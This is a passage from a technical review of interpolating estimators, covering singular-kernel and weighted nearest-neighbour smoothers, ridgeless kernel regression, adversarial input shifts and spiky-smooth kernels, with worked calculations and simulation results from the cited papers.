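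The constants can still matter. In a simulation with 80 points on [−2, 2], a noise variance of 0.5 and polynomials of degree 7, Chhor and colleagues compared singular kernels with a = 0.2 to a box kernel, each at its best bandwidth. For f(x) = x³ − x, the mean squared error was about 0.037 with the singular kernels and 0.013 with the box. For f(x) = x + cos(3x), the errors were about 0.042 and 0.015. Removing the small spikes with a running median brought the errors down to the level of the box kernel, but the result no longer interpolates. In the same setting, Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, chose bandwidths on separate validation data and found a smaller gap for x³ − x, with median errors of 0.093 and 0.072. For a plain weighted average in one dimension, the calculation above gives a variance increase of only 7% at a = 0.2.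 The asymptotic formula is evidently a poor guide to the increase in error for a high-degree fit to 80 points.

### The objection that any estimator can be altered at the data points

Overwriting a good estimator's values at the n training inputs makes it interpolate the data without changing its risk, so the optimality theorem may seem empty. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov answer that their estimator needs no such alteration, because its weight formula produces the exact fit by itself and the estimate tends to yᵢ as x approaches xᵢ. Chhor and colleagues concede more, calling the result "not surprising at all" under mean squared risk because anyone could add extremely thin spikes to an accurate estimator by hand. They credit the singular kernel with producing both the spikes and the adaptation to unknown smoothness automatically.

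The theorem shows that a natural smoothing rule can fit noise exactly and still predict optimally. The fitted function is also continuous when the kernel fades to zero at the edge of the ball, as 1/‖u‖^a × (1 − ‖u‖)² does. But the theorem gives no reason to interpolate. In the worked case, capping the kernel at 10 leaves the variance and bias practically unchanged and removes most of the fit to the noise. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov call the optimal rate at each fixed x surprising, but it is not specific to the singular kernel, since an estimator whose values are overwritten to match the data at the observed points has it too.

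The objection is stronger under a criterion that is sensitive to spikes. Peng and Yang measure the worst error within a distance r of each new input, as if an adversary could shift the input slightly before the estimator sees it. They prove that every exact interpolator has extra risk of order nr^d under this criterion when nr^d is small. The extra risk arises because nr^d is, up to a constant, the expected number of data points within distance r, and the estimate equals a noisy response at each of them. If nr^d does not tend to zero, neither does the interpolator's risk. With r held fixed, more data makes the problem worse because it adds spikes.

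In the worked case, a new input lands in a spike about once in 100 million draws, but about three data points lie within 0.01 of it on average, so an adversary who can shift it by that much can nearly always move it into a spike. Peng and Yang saw the same effect in simulation. With 80 points, f(x) = x³ − x and shifts of up to 0.05, the median error of an ordinary local polynomial rose from 0.072 to 0.158. When they changed the same polynomial only at the data points, so that it came within 0.3 of each response, the error rose from 0.072 to 0.489. The singular kernel fits the data without such an artificial change, but its error still rose from 0.093 to 0.827.

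The bound covers all exact interpolators, so no choice of weights can avoid this drawback. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra had already proved a version for classification. If every input has some label noise, the points where a consistent interpolating classifier disagrees with the best classifier eventually come arbitrarily close to every input, even though their total probability tends to zero. *Mind the spikes* (2023) similarly shows that, for kernel regression and wide neural networks in a fixed dimension, benign overfitting is possible only if the estimator has large enough derivatives.

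## How risk varies among interpolating nearest-neighbour and kernel smoothers

The weighted nearest-neighbour rules and kernel smoothers that reach optimal rates fit the data exactly for every positive singularity exponent a, so training error can't be used to compare exponents. The risk at new inputs still depends on a. How it depends on a differs between smoothers that use only nearby points, set by a bandwidth h or a fixed number k of neighbours, and smoothers that give every training point some weight.

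### The exponent with a fixed number of neighbours

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Benefit of Interpolation in Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, studied k-nearest neighbours with weights proportional to 1/distance^a. Earlier work had shown that this rule reaches the optimal rate, so they worked out the constant multiplying that rate. At a = 0 the prediction is the unweighted average of the k nearest responses, and in the limit of large a it equals the nearest neighbour's response.

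Fix a test input x and the distance to its (k + 1)th neighbour. The k nearer points then behave like independent draws from the uniform distribution on a ball with that radius. Let u be the distance from x to one of them, as a fraction of the radius. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so u has density d·u^(d−1), which gives three averages:

E[u^(−a)] = d/(d − a), E[u^(−2a)] = d/(d − 2a), E[u^(2−a)] = d/(d + 2 − a).

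The variance of the prediction is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. For large k, this is σ²/k times E[u^(−2a)]/(E[u^(−a)])². The bias comes from the curvature of f and from the slope of the input density, since the leading effect of the slope of f cancels between neighbours on opposite sides of x. It is therefore proportional to the weighted average of the squared distance, E[u^(2−a)]/E[u^(−a)]. Compared with plain k-nearest neighbours at the same k, the exponent multiplies

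the variance by (d − a)²/(d(d − 2a)),

the squared bias by (d − a)²(d + 2)²/((d + 2 − a)²d²).

For small a, the first factor is about 1 + a²/d² and the second about 1 − 4a/(d(d + 2)). The increase in variance is proportional to a², while the decrease in squared bias is proportional to a. A small enough positive a therefore lowers the risk whenever the plain rule has some bias. If f is constant, equal weights are best. The theorem requires a to be below d/3, f and the input density to be smooth, and the density to stay above a positive constant.

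To turn the two factors into a risk, we need to know how much of the plain rule's risk is bias. When f has two derivatives, the plain rule's variance is proportional to 1/k and its squared bias to k^(4/d). At the best k, the squared bias is then d/4 times the variance. If the weighted rule uses the same k, its risk relative to the plain rule is

(variance factor + (d/4) × squared-bias factor)/(1 + d/4).

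With d = 2, variance makes up two-thirds of the plain rule's risk, and the formulas give:

| a | Variance factor | Squared-bias factor | Risk ratio, same k | Risk ratio, best k for each a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.003 | 0.949 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| 0.25 | 1.021 | 0.871 | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 0.4 | 1.067 | 0.790 | 0.974 | 0.965 |
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.735 | 0.995 | 0.976 |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | 0.678 | 1.043 | 1.006 |

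At a = 0.25, the weighted rule has 2% higher variance and 13% lower squared bias than the plain rule, which makes its risk about 3% lower. At a = 0.6, the increase in variance makes its risk about 4% higher. The two rules have equal risk near a = 0.52.

The last column gives the ratio when k is chosen again for each exponent. It equals the variance factor to the power 4/(d + 4) times the squared-bias factor to the power d/(d + 4). The best k is larger than for the plain rule, by about 5% at a = 0.25 and 22% at a = 0.6, because the weighted rule has less bias at the same k and can use more neighbours to reduce its variance.

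Neither ratio depends on f, the noise or the distribution of the inputs. Xing and colleagues prove that the same ratios hold in binary classification for the excess error over the best possible classifier. The gain is small in every dimension. With the best a and k, it is about 4% at d = 2, 5% at d = 5, 4% at d = 10 and less than 1% at d = 100. In high dimensions, the k neighbours are all nearly the same distance from x, so distance-based weights barely differ from equal ones.

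Xing and colleagues also measured how much a classifier depends on its training sample, using the probability that two classifiers trained on independent samples disagree about a new input. This probability depends on the variance but not on the bias, which both classifiers share. At the same k, the weighted rule is therefore less stable than the plain rule, with disagreement about 1% more frequent at d = 2 and a = 0.25. With the best k for each rule, disagreement is about 2% less frequent for the weighted rule.

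### No peak where training error reaches zero

At a = 0, each training response has weight 1/k in its own fitted value, so with k = 20 and negligible bias, training error is 0.95σ². For any positive a, training error is zero. Test risk does not jump in this way, and at d = 2, raising a from 0 to 0.01 lowers it by about 0.2%. As a increases further, test risk falls to a minimum and then rises, forming a single U-shaped curve on which every rule with a > 0 interpolates.

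In the first version of the paper, Xing, Song and Cheng (2019) linked this U to double descent. They joined it to an ordinary U-shaped curve for weighting schemes that do not interpolate, forming a W with plain k-nearest neighbours at the central peak. They placed the weights that Samworth derived in 2012, which are the best possible when weights depend only on a neighbour's rank, at the bottom of the left-hand dip. Samworth's rule does not interpolate, because none of its weights exceeds (1 + d/2)/k, and it has lower risk than every interpolating rule in the family. At d = 2, its risk is 0.92 of the plain rule's, compared with 0.96 for the best singular weights.

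The two halves of the W have different horizontal axes. With d = 2, the nearest neighbour's weight can be close to 2/k under Samworth's scheme, is exactly 1/k under plain k-nearest neighbours, and is larger than 1/k under singular weights. From left to right, this weight therefore falls and then rises, and the peak is at plain k-nearest neighbours, where it stops falling. A direct path from Samworth's weights to singular ones could avoid the peak.

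In the 2022 version, Xing and colleagues are more cautious and call the two phenomena only "somewhat similar". They distinguish the level of over-parametrisation, which is the complexity of the estimator's function class, from the level of interpolation, which is how strongly the nearest neighbour affects a prediction. Research on double descent varies the first, whereas they vary the second and keep the dimension fixed. The source of the improvement also differs. In minimum-norm least squares, adding features past the threshold lowers the variance and raises the bias, whereas in their estimator a larger exponent lowers the bias and raises the variance.

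Xing and colleagues prove that shifting a little weight from farther to closer neighbours lowers the risk for a general class of weights, including weights that stay finite at distance zero. Singular weights are one way to make this shift. They also make the estimator fit the data exactly, but the exact fit does not cause the lower risk.

In their simulations, with 2,048 training points in two or five dimensions and 500 repetitions, the measured risk ratios followed the theoretical curves closely, even at a = 0.35d, slightly outside the range of the theorem. The effect is hard to see in smaller samples because measured ratios can differ from their theoretical values by 0.02 at n = 1,000, as Samworth had found.

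The evidence from real data is weaker. The best positive exponent gave a lower test error than plain k-nearest neighbours on all five classification datasets tested. The error fell from 22.24% to 22.01% when predicting whether an abalone has more than ten shell rings, and from 4.97% to 4.66% on MNIST digits. However, Xing and colleagues chose k on the test data and reported the best of several exponents, which favours the weighted rule. The MNIST gain is also much larger than expected from the formula, which gives a reduction in excess error of at most about 0.1% when d = 784. Digit images probably vary in far fewer than 784 directions, in which case the formula needs a smaller d, but choosing k and a on the test data could also account for part of the gain.

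### The exponent without a bandwidth

Without a cut-off, every training point has some weight, and the exponent alone determines how local the smoother is. Barzilai and colleagues studied this version for two classes, labelled −1 and +1, with labels flipped at rate q. The rule predicts the sign of Σᵢ yᵢ/‖x − xᵢ‖^a. They assumed that the true class is constant in some neighbourhood of almost every input.

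By their definitions, overfitting is catastrophic when a < d, benign when a = d, and tempered when a > d. The 1998 theorem on the Hilbert kernel estimate implies the benign case. In the tempered range, the error against the true labels lies between a power of q and q times a power of log(1/q). At a = 2d, for example, the bounds are proportional to q⁴ and q(log(1/q))².

Overfitting is tempered when the exponent a exceeds d because a fixed number k of nearest neighbours then typically outweighs all the other points together. By the same distance argument as for the Hilbert estimate, the i-th nearest point to x typically has a raw weight proportional to 1/i^(a/d), and the sum of these weights over all i converges for a > d. If the points are at their typical distances, k = 1 is enough at a = 2d, k = 2 at a = 1.5d, and k ≈ 580 at a = 1.1d. If all k labels are correct, the prediction is too, so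 the error is at most the probability that at least one of them has flipped, 1 − (1 − q)^k ≤ kq. If all k have flipped, the prediction is wrong, so the error is at least q^k. Actual distances fluctuate, and Barzilai and colleagues control this by expressing the distances in terms of sums of independent exponential variables. Their final upper bound has a power of log(1/q) in place of k.

The proof that a small exponent is catastrophic uses an example in which a small class sits inside a large one. A fraction c of the inputs lies in a ball of radius 1/4 and has label −1. The rest lie in a surrounding shell with radii from 3/4 to 1 and have label +1. For a below d, the average of 1/distance^a over the inner ball is finite, so the total weights of the inner and outer points both grow in proportion to n. If c is small enough, the outer points outweigh the inner points at every sample size.

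When d = 2, a = 1 and c = 0.1, the average of 1/distance from the centre of the disc is 8 over the inner points and about 1.14 over the outer ones. The total weights are 0.8n and 1.03n, so the rule gives the centre the wrong label. Away from the centre, the inner total is smaller and the outer total larger, so the rule misclassifies the whole disc and its error tends to 10%. Label noise multiplies the expected votes of both groups by 1 − 2q, so it does not change the outcome.

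"Overfitting" is a poor description of the failure when a is below d. By the law of large numbers, the weighted average of the labels at x converges to an average over the whole population, so the noise cancels out, and the rule would misclassify the disc even if every label were correct. Between its spikes, the fitted function is too smooth, as if the bandwidth were as wide as the data. When a is above d, the bias vanishes, but the noise of a few neighbours remains. The bias-variance trade-off therefore explains why prediction quality is not monotone in a, even though training error is zero throughout.

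### Simulations and the choice of exponent

Barzilai and colleagues simulated a one-dimensional version of this example with 2,000 training points and 50 runs per setting. A tenth of the inputs came from the interval (0, 1/4), with label −1, and the rest came from (3/4, 1), with label +1. When the exponent fell below 1, the error quickly reached 0.1 at every noise level, so the rule misclassified the entire smaller class. Above 1, the error rose gradually, by an amount that depended on q.

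In a second experiment, the inputs lay on the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space. The smaller class was a cap around one pole that contained a tenth of the inputs. The best exponent was 2, the dimension of the surface rather than of the surrounding space. The theorems do not cover this case because they require a density in the full space, but the same argument about volumes should apply on a smooth surface.

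Analysts rarely know the intrinsic dimension of their data, the number of directions in which the inputs really vary. In *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025), Barzilai and colleagues suggest overestimating it when setting a, because an exponent that is too large does less harm than one that is too small.

Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate the dimension depends on the amount of noise. As the exponent a goes to infinity, the rule becomes one-nearest-neighbour, whose error against the true labels is q. In the interval experiment with q = 0.04, this is 4%, compared with 10% for an exponent that is much too small. With q = 0.3, it would be 30%, and overestimating the dimension by a wide margin would be the worse mistake. The choice of exponent matters much less with a cut-off whose bandwidth is chosen on held-out data.

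### Why one theorem needs a below d/2 and the other a = d

The optimality theorem of Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov requires an exponent below d/2, a range in which the smoother without a cut-off can fail catastrophically. The two results are compatible because a bandwidth limits the bias whatever the exponent, so the exponent only has to keep the variance low. Without a bandwidth, the exponent also has to make the influence of distant points negligible.

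The next table gives the variance when a cut-off includes N points and the bias when there is no cut-off. The variance orders follow from the spike calculations for singular kernels.

| Exponent | Variance with a cut-off, divided by σ² | Bias without a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| below d/2 | order 1/N | can persist |
| between d/2 and d | order N^(1−d/a) | can persist |
| d | about 1/ln N | vanishes |
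| above d | does not vanish | vanishes |

Without a cut-off, only the exponent a = d removes both the bias and the noise. With a cut-off, any exponent up to d gives a consistent estimator if h shrinks slowly enough, but only exponents below d/2 keep the variance on the same order as that of a plain average. For d = 2 and N = 1,000, the variance is about 0.0011σ² at a = 0.5 and roughly 0.025σ² at a = 1.5, which is the variance of a plain average of 40 responses.

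The stricter condition in the risk-ratio theorem, a below d/3, comes from the proof. Xing and colleagues approximate sums of weighted responses by a normal distribution, and the error bound for that approximation requires the cube of the raw weight to have a finite mean.

### The cost of small changes to the inputs

Xing and colleagues also studied how the classifier performs when its input is shifted from the true one by up to a distance r. They considered random shifts, "black-box" attacks by an adversary who trains a separate model on independent data and uses it to choose the shift, and "white-box" attacks by an adversary who knows the fitted classifier.

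Random shifts and black-box attacks raise the risk only slightly, because a random shift is very unlikely to end in one of the thin spikes and an adversary without the training data does not know where they are. If the size r of the shift is at most of order n^(−2/(d+4)), the classifier keeps its usual rate of convergence, and for shifts of smaller order the risk ratios also stay the same. Larger shifts, up to sizes well above the typical spacing n^(−1/d) between data points, add an error of order at most r².

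Under a white-box attack, the excess error of the interpolating classifier stays above a positive constant if the labels are noisy and r is much larger than n^(−1/d), because a test point then almost always has a mislabelled training point within distance r. Plain k-nearest neighbours avoids this because it averages k labels even at a training point.

Under white-box attacks, risk jumps where training error reaches zero, because the extra risk of order nr^d that Peng and Yang proved for exact interpolators applies at any positive a. The jump arises partly because the adversary is allowed unlimited precision. With d = 2 and k = 20, a data point has at least half of the total weight only at query points within a few millionths of the neighbourhood's radius at a = 0.25, and within about 10^(−130) of it at a = 0.01. An adversary who knows the training inputs can target these spikes directly,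 but a search over a grid of nearby points would almost certainly miss them.

Peng and Yang also examined estimators that fit every response to within a tolerance t instead of exactly. With normal noise, the extra risk disappears once t is a large enough multiple of √(log n). The largest of n noise terms is about that size, so an estimator with this tolerance can ignore nearly all of the noise. If t stays below a fixed multiple of σ, the extra risk has the same order as for an exact fit. In between, for t up to (log n)^b with b below 1/2 and r at least of order n^(−1/d), the risk cannot fall as fast as any negative power of n.

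Their simulation used 80 points, f(x) = x³ − x and shifts of up to 0.05. The local polynomial had a median error of 0.158. Changing it at the data points so that it came within about 0.91 of every response raised this error only to 0.203, compared with 0.827 for the singular kernel. Only about one response in five is farther than 0.91 from f, so this change copies little noise. The error of one-nearest-neighbour regression, the limit of large a, rose from 0.534 without shifts to 0.959 with them.

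The simulations also support the prediction that more data increases the error of an exact fit when r is fixed. For f(x) = x + cos(3x) and shifts of up to 0.1, raising n from 80 to 300 lowered the local polynomial's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular kernel's from 1.233 to 2.246. A typical input has about 4 training points within 0.1 at n = 80 and about 15 at n = 300, and the adversary can pick the noisiest. Once nr^d exceeds a constant times log n, the risk of an exact interpolator grows like log(nr^d). It eventually exceeds the risk of predicting zero everywhere, which stays bounded because f is bounded.

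A higher dimension helps here because the data points are farther apart. With 10,000 points, the critical shift size n^(−1/d) is 0.01 when d = 2 and about 0.4 when d = 10.

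## Kernel regression without a ridge penalty

Nearest-neighbour rules and kernel smoothers with singular weights average the responses around x, and the analyst controls the width of their spikes through the exponent and the cut-off. Kernel ridge regression with λ = 0, known as ridgeless kernel regression or minimum-norm kernel interpolation, also interpolates but offers no such direct control. It gives the minimum-norm solution, so the norm determines how far the noise in one response spreads.

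### Weights from the inverse kernel matrix

With λ = 0, the kernel ridge formula becomes

f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀG⁻¹y,

where k(x) lists the similarities K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ) and G is the kernel matrix of the training inputs, as before. The weights on the responses are therefore the entries of G⁻¹k(x). The Nadaraya-Watson smoother also starts from k(x), but it divides by the sum of the entries, so its weights are non-negative and add up to one. Multiplying by G⁻¹ guarantees neither.

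Suppose a training set has inputs 0 and 1 with responses y₁ and y₂, and the kernel is the Gaussian K(x, z) = exp(−(x − z)²/2). At a new input of 2, the kernel values are 0.14 and 0.61, and Nadaraya-Watson predicts 0.18y₁ + 0.82y₂. The ridgeless fit predicts −0.37y₁ + 0.83y₂. Raising y₁ lowers this prediction because the fitted curve continues the trend between the two training points. The ridgeless weights add up to 0.46, and they all tend to zero far from the data, as does the prediction. Adding a training input would rescale the existing Nadaraya-Watson weights by a common factor, whereas each ridgeless weight depends on the relative positions of all the inputs.

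For the Gaussian kernel and the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − z‖/h), G is invertible whenever the inputs are distinct, so the estimator interpolates at every sample size and bandwidth. These kernels correspond to least squares with infinitely many basis functions, so p is always larger than n. The random-feature models of 2019 crossed a threshold as the number of features grew, but there is no threshold in the infinite-feature limit. As λ varies, training error reaches zero only at λ = 0, much as it does for nearest neighbours only at k = 1.

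### A hidden ridge in high dimension

*Just Interpolate* (Liang and Rakhlin, 2018) gives conditions under which the ridgeless fit predicts well. The kernels have the form K(x, z) = g(⟨x, z⟩/d), where g is smooth and curved, and the results extend to kernels that depend on distance. The dimension d grows in proportion to n. The inputs are linear transformations of vectors with independent entries, the noise variance is bounded, and f belongs to the kernel's function space.

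The mechanism comes from a theorem by El Karoui about large kernel matrices. Two independent inputs in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, so ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩/d is close to zero for i ≠ j, and a straight line approximates g well there. On the diagonal, ⟨xᵢ, xᵢ⟩/d is close to the average variance of the coordinates, τ, which is not small. The diagonal entries therefore exceed the straight-line value by

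γ = g(τ) − g(0) − g′(0)τ.

For example, let g(t) = exp(2t) and τ = 0.5. A typical off-diagonal pair with ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩/d = 0.02 has similarity 1.041, and the line 1 + 2t gives 1.040. On the diagonal, the similarity is 2.72 and the line gives 2, so γ = 0.72. G is then approximately a linear kernel matrix plus 0.72 times the identity, and a ridge penalty also adds a multiple of the identity. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all the training inputs, so the line closely approximates its similarities to them. Away from the data points, the interpolating fit therefore behaves like a linear regression with a ridge penalty of γ.

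For centred data, Liang and Rakhlin's bound on the variance is proportional to

(σ²/d) Σⱼ ℓⱼ/(γ/g′(0) + ℓⱼ)²,

where the ℓⱼ are the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩/d. No term can exceed g′(0)/(4γ), however small its eigenvalue, so the curvature of g prevents the blow-up that linear least squares suffers near d = n. The bound on the squared bias is small when the eigenvalues of G decay quickly. The two requirements pull in different directions, as their calculations for d = 100 and n = 500 show. The hidden ridge in the table is γ/g′(0), and the bounds leave out constant factors.

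| Decay of the input variances | Hidden ridge | Variance bound | Squared-bias bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.005 | 14.3 | 0.08 |
| medium | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| slow | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.62 |

When the inputs vary in very few directions, τ is small and the hidden ridge is too weak, while inputs that vary equally in many directions make the fit shrink away the signal. In simulations, test error was lowest when the eigenvalues of the input covariance decayed at an intermediate rate. Liang and Rakhlin also give cases where the whole bound goes to zero. Suppose one coordinate has variance 1, the others have variance ε, and n is larger than d. The estimator's variance is then at most of order d/(nε) and its squared bias at most of order ε. Setting ε = √(d/n) makes both bounds of order √(d/n), which goes to zero as n/d grows. But when all coordinates are independent normal variables with equal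 variance, the estimator's actual variance is large, so a sharper proof could not give a small error bound.

Their experiments fitted a Gaussian kernel to each of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits, with one digit coded as 1 and the other as −1. Each fit used roughly 10,000 images with d = 784. The ridgeless fit (λ = 0) had lower test error than λ = 0.1 or λ = 1 for all 45 pairs. On a finer grid from 0 to 1.28, it was best for all but one pair. The smallest positive value on that grid was 0.01, so a weaker penalty might still have helped. As in the random-feature experiment on MNIST, the labels have too little noise to test whether fitting noise is harmless.

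### One dimension, worked out

The hidden ridge depends on inputs being nearly perpendicular, which cannot hold for many points in a space of fixed dimension. The Laplace kernel in one dimension is simple enough to calculate what happens instead. Up to a factor of 1/2, its squared norm is

h∫f′(x)²dx + (1/h)∫f(x)²dx.

Between two neighbouring data points, the function that minimises this satisfies f″ = f/h². Let the points be a distance g apart, let c = g/h, and let u be the position of x between them, from 0 to 1. The solution is

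f̂(x) = [sinh((1 − u)c)y₁ + sinh(uc)y₂]/sinh(c).

If the bandwidth is much larger than the gap, c is close to zero and the curve is a straight line between the points. If the bandwidth is much smaller, the curve has a narrow peak at each point and drops to zero between them. The table gives the risk for equally spaced inputs, with σ² = 1 and f equal to 1 near x, averaged over positions between the data points.

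| Bandwidth divided by gap | Variance | Squared bias | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| very small | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The table omits the sample size because the risk depends only on the ratio of bandwidth to gap. More data makes the gaps smaller, but no ratio brings the risk below about 0.50. A wide kernel copies noise across the whole gap, while a narrow one keeps the noise near each data point but fails to estimate f elsewhere.

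### Inconsistency in fixed dimension

In *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) proved a result of this kind for randomly placed inputs in any fixed odd dimension. They assume that the input density lies between two positive constants on the unit ball, that f is smooth and not identically zero, and that the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With probability at least 1 − O(1/√n), the excess risk exceeds a positive constant for all bandwidths simultaneously, so choosing the bandwidth from the data cannot make the interpolant consistent.

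Their proof has the same two cases as the table. When the bandwidth is at least of the order of the typical spacing n^(−1/d), the fitted function is smooth on that scale, so its error of size 1 at each data point extends over a neighbourhood. When the bandwidth is below a small enough multiple of the spacing, the squared size of the fitted function is at most two-thirds that of f, so the squared error is at least (1 − √(2/3))², or about 3%, of the squared size of f. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every bandwidth.

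Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, extended this to a family of kernels whose function spaces are Sobolev spaces. The norms of these spaces measure derivatives up to order m, where m need not be a whole number. The theorem holds in every dimension d for d/2 < m < 3d/4 and for all bandwidths below 1. For the Laplace kernel, m is (d + 1)/2, which falls in this range when d > 2. Neither theorem covers the Laplace kernel in two dimensions.

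A scaling argument shows why these interpolants fail when the bandwidth is not tiny.

1. A spike of height 1 and width r has m-th derivatives of order 1/r^m over a volume of order r^d. Its squared norm is therefore of order r^(d−2m), which grows as r shrinks, because m is larger than d/2.

2. One way to interpolate is to put a bump at every data point, with a width of the order of the spacing n^(−1/d). The n bumps have a total squared norm of order n × n^((2m−d)/d) = n^(2m/d). The minimum-norm interpolant cannot have a larger norm than this.

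3. If the interpolant had spikes of width r at most data points, their total squared norm would be of order n × r^(d−2m). By step 2 this is at most of order n^(2m/d), which forces r to be at least of order n^(−1/d).

4. The n spikes then cover a volume of at least order n × r^d, which is a constant. The noise therefore affects a fixed share of the input space however large n is.

A singular kernel smoother escapes this conclusion because nothing in its formula penalises steepness.

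Step 2 treats the points as evenly spread, but the closest pair among n random points is about n^(−2/d) apart. If their two responses differ, the curve between them must be very steep. This pair alone contributes about n^(4m/d−2) to the squared norm, which exceeds n^(2m/d) when m > d. Buchholz identifies this change at m = d as the fundamental limit of the proof method and thinks the condition m < 3d/4 could probably be relaxed to m < d. Buchholz conjectures that smoother kernels are also inconsistent.

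In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) considered not only the minimum-norm interpolant but any interpolant whose norm is within a factor A of the minimum. For the same range of m in the squared-norm case, they proved that its excess risk is at least a constant times A^(−2d/(2m−d)). The scaling argument gives the same power, since a norm A times larger permits narrower spikes. With d = 3 and m = 2, the bound is proportional to A^(−6), so doubling the norm lowers it by a factor of 64. An interpolant with a modestly larger norm can thus be much better than the minimum-norm one, but a fixed factor A never makes it consistent. Their theorem also covers many losses besides squared error, and norms built from other powers of the derivatives, for which the estimator is no longer a linear smoother.

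In *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022), Beaglehole and colleagues studied kernels that depend only on x − z, including the Gaussian, under some conditions on their Fourier transforms. They placed the training inputs on a regular grid, which removes the difficulty of close pairs, and found that no bandwidth gives consistency for any non-zero f. The case f = 0 is an exception because a very narrow kernel correctly predicts zero almost everywhere, as the one-dimensional table shows.

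Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, reports that Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that for a class of kernels with power-law eigenvalues, the excess risk cannot fall as fast as any negative power of n. This does not rule out a rate such as 1/ln n, which the Hilbert kernel estimate attains. Yang shows that under the same conditions the error does not vanish when measured in a norm slightly stronger than the average squared error. Such a norm also counts some of the steepness of the error, so it picks up spikes that barely affect the average.

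### Eigenvalue decay and the three kinds of overfitting

The theorems above show that the excess risk stays positive, but they don't show how large it is. Mallinar and colleagues estimated its size from the kernel's eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much weight the kernel gives to each of a sequence of orthogonal functions. For smooth kernels, the early functions vary slowly and the later ones oscillate quickly. They used a formula that several groups derived with methods from statistical physics. The calculation is not rigorous, but it usually matches experiments closely.

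The formula gives each eigenfunction a learnability

Lⱼ = μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ),

a number between 0 and 1 for how much of that function the fit can recover from n observations. In the ridgeless case, κ takes the value at which the Lⱼ add up to n. As n grows, the error due to f vanishes under mild conditions, and the test error on noisy responses approaches

σ² × n/(n − ΣⱼLⱼ²).

Because ΣⱼLⱼ = n, the denominator equals ΣⱼLⱼ(1 − Lⱼ), so only partly learned functions contribute to it. If every function were either fully learned or ignored, exactly n functions would fit the n data points and the denominator would be zero, as happens at the least-squares peak at p = n.

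Suppose that μⱼ = 1/j^b for some b > 1. For large n, the sums become integrals:

ΣⱼLⱼ ≈ κ^(−1/b) ∫₀^∞ du/(1 + u^b), ΣⱼLⱼ² ≈ κ^(−1/b) ∫₀^∞ du/(1 + u^b)².

Integrating the first integral by parts shows that the second is (1 − 1/b) times the first. Hence ΣⱼLⱼ² ≈ (1 − 1/b)n, the denominator is n/b, and the limiting test error is bσ². The excess risk is (b − 1)σ², so overfitting is tempered for every power law. Mallinar and colleagues confirmed the value bσ² in simulations with Gaussian eigenfunctions.

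The Laplace kernel has b = (d + 1)/d when its bandwidth is fixed. The limiting test error is then (1 + 1/d)σ², and the excess risk is σ²/d. This would be 0.33σ² in three dimensions and 0.1σ² in ten. In one dimension, the formula gives σ², but the direct calculation with a wide bandwidth gives 0.67σ². The two differ because the formula treats the eigenfunctions' values as independent random numbers, which is far from true in one dimension. Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge that one should check this assumption for each kernel. In their experiments with the Laplace kernel, the limiting risk fell roughly as 1/d, so the formula's values are best read as a guide to how the risk changes with dimension.

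Eigenvalues that decay more slowly than any such power law, for example μⱼ = 1/(j(log j)^b) with b > 1, lead to benign overfitting. The fit then spreads the noise over a huge number of eigenfunctions, each of which it barely learns. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no standard kernel with this property in a fixed dimension, and left finding a closed-form example as an open problem.

At the other extreme, the eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel decay roughly like exp(−j^(2/d)). Few functions are partly learned, and the denominator in the formula is only of order n^(1−2/d), so the test error grows like n^(2/d). In two dimensions the error is proportional to n. In ten dimensions the sample must grow 100,000-fold to raise the error tenfold, which helps explain why a Gaussian kernel can seem harmless on moderate samples of high-dimensional data. Mallinar and colleagues fitted pure noise on a sphere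 with three methods. The error of the Gaussian kernel with a ridge fell towards zero, that of the ridgeless Laplace kernel levelled off, and that of the ridgeless Gaussian kernel kept growing.

Shrinking the Gaussian bandwidth as n grows stops this growth. But in 2024 Medvedev and colleagues concluded, using the same kind of approximate formula, that no choice of bandwidth gives consistency in a fixed dimension.

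### Spiky-smooth kernels

All these negative results concern kernels with a single length scale. Haas and colleagues, in *Mind the spikes*, found an exception by combining two scales. Let K₀ be a smooth kernel, and let S be a second kernel with S(x, x) = 1 and a bandwidth far smaller than the distance between any two training inputs. The combined kernel is

K(x, z) = K₀(x, z) + ρS(x, z),

with a small positive ρ. On the training inputs, S is zero between distinct points and one on the diagonal, so the kernel matrix is G₀ + ρI. The coefficients of the ridgeless fit are α = (G₀ + ρI)⁻¹y, and the prediction is

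f̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK₀(x, xᵢ) + ρ Σᵢ αᵢS(x, xᵢ).

The first sum is ordinary kernel ridge regression with kernel K₀ and penalty ρ. The second sum equals ραᵢ at xᵢ, which is the ridge fit's residual there, and is zero except very close to the data points. The combined function therefore interpolates the data but equals the smooth ridge fit everywhere else except very close to those points.

If the analyst chooses ρ as one would choose a ridge penalty and makes S narrow enough, the interpolating fit has the same limiting risk as kernel ridge regression, so it is consistent whenever kernel ridge regression is. For example, 10,000 random points in the unit square have a spacing of about 0.01, but the closest pair is typically about 0.0001 apart. Spikes of radius 0.00001 around these points would cover about three millionths of the square.

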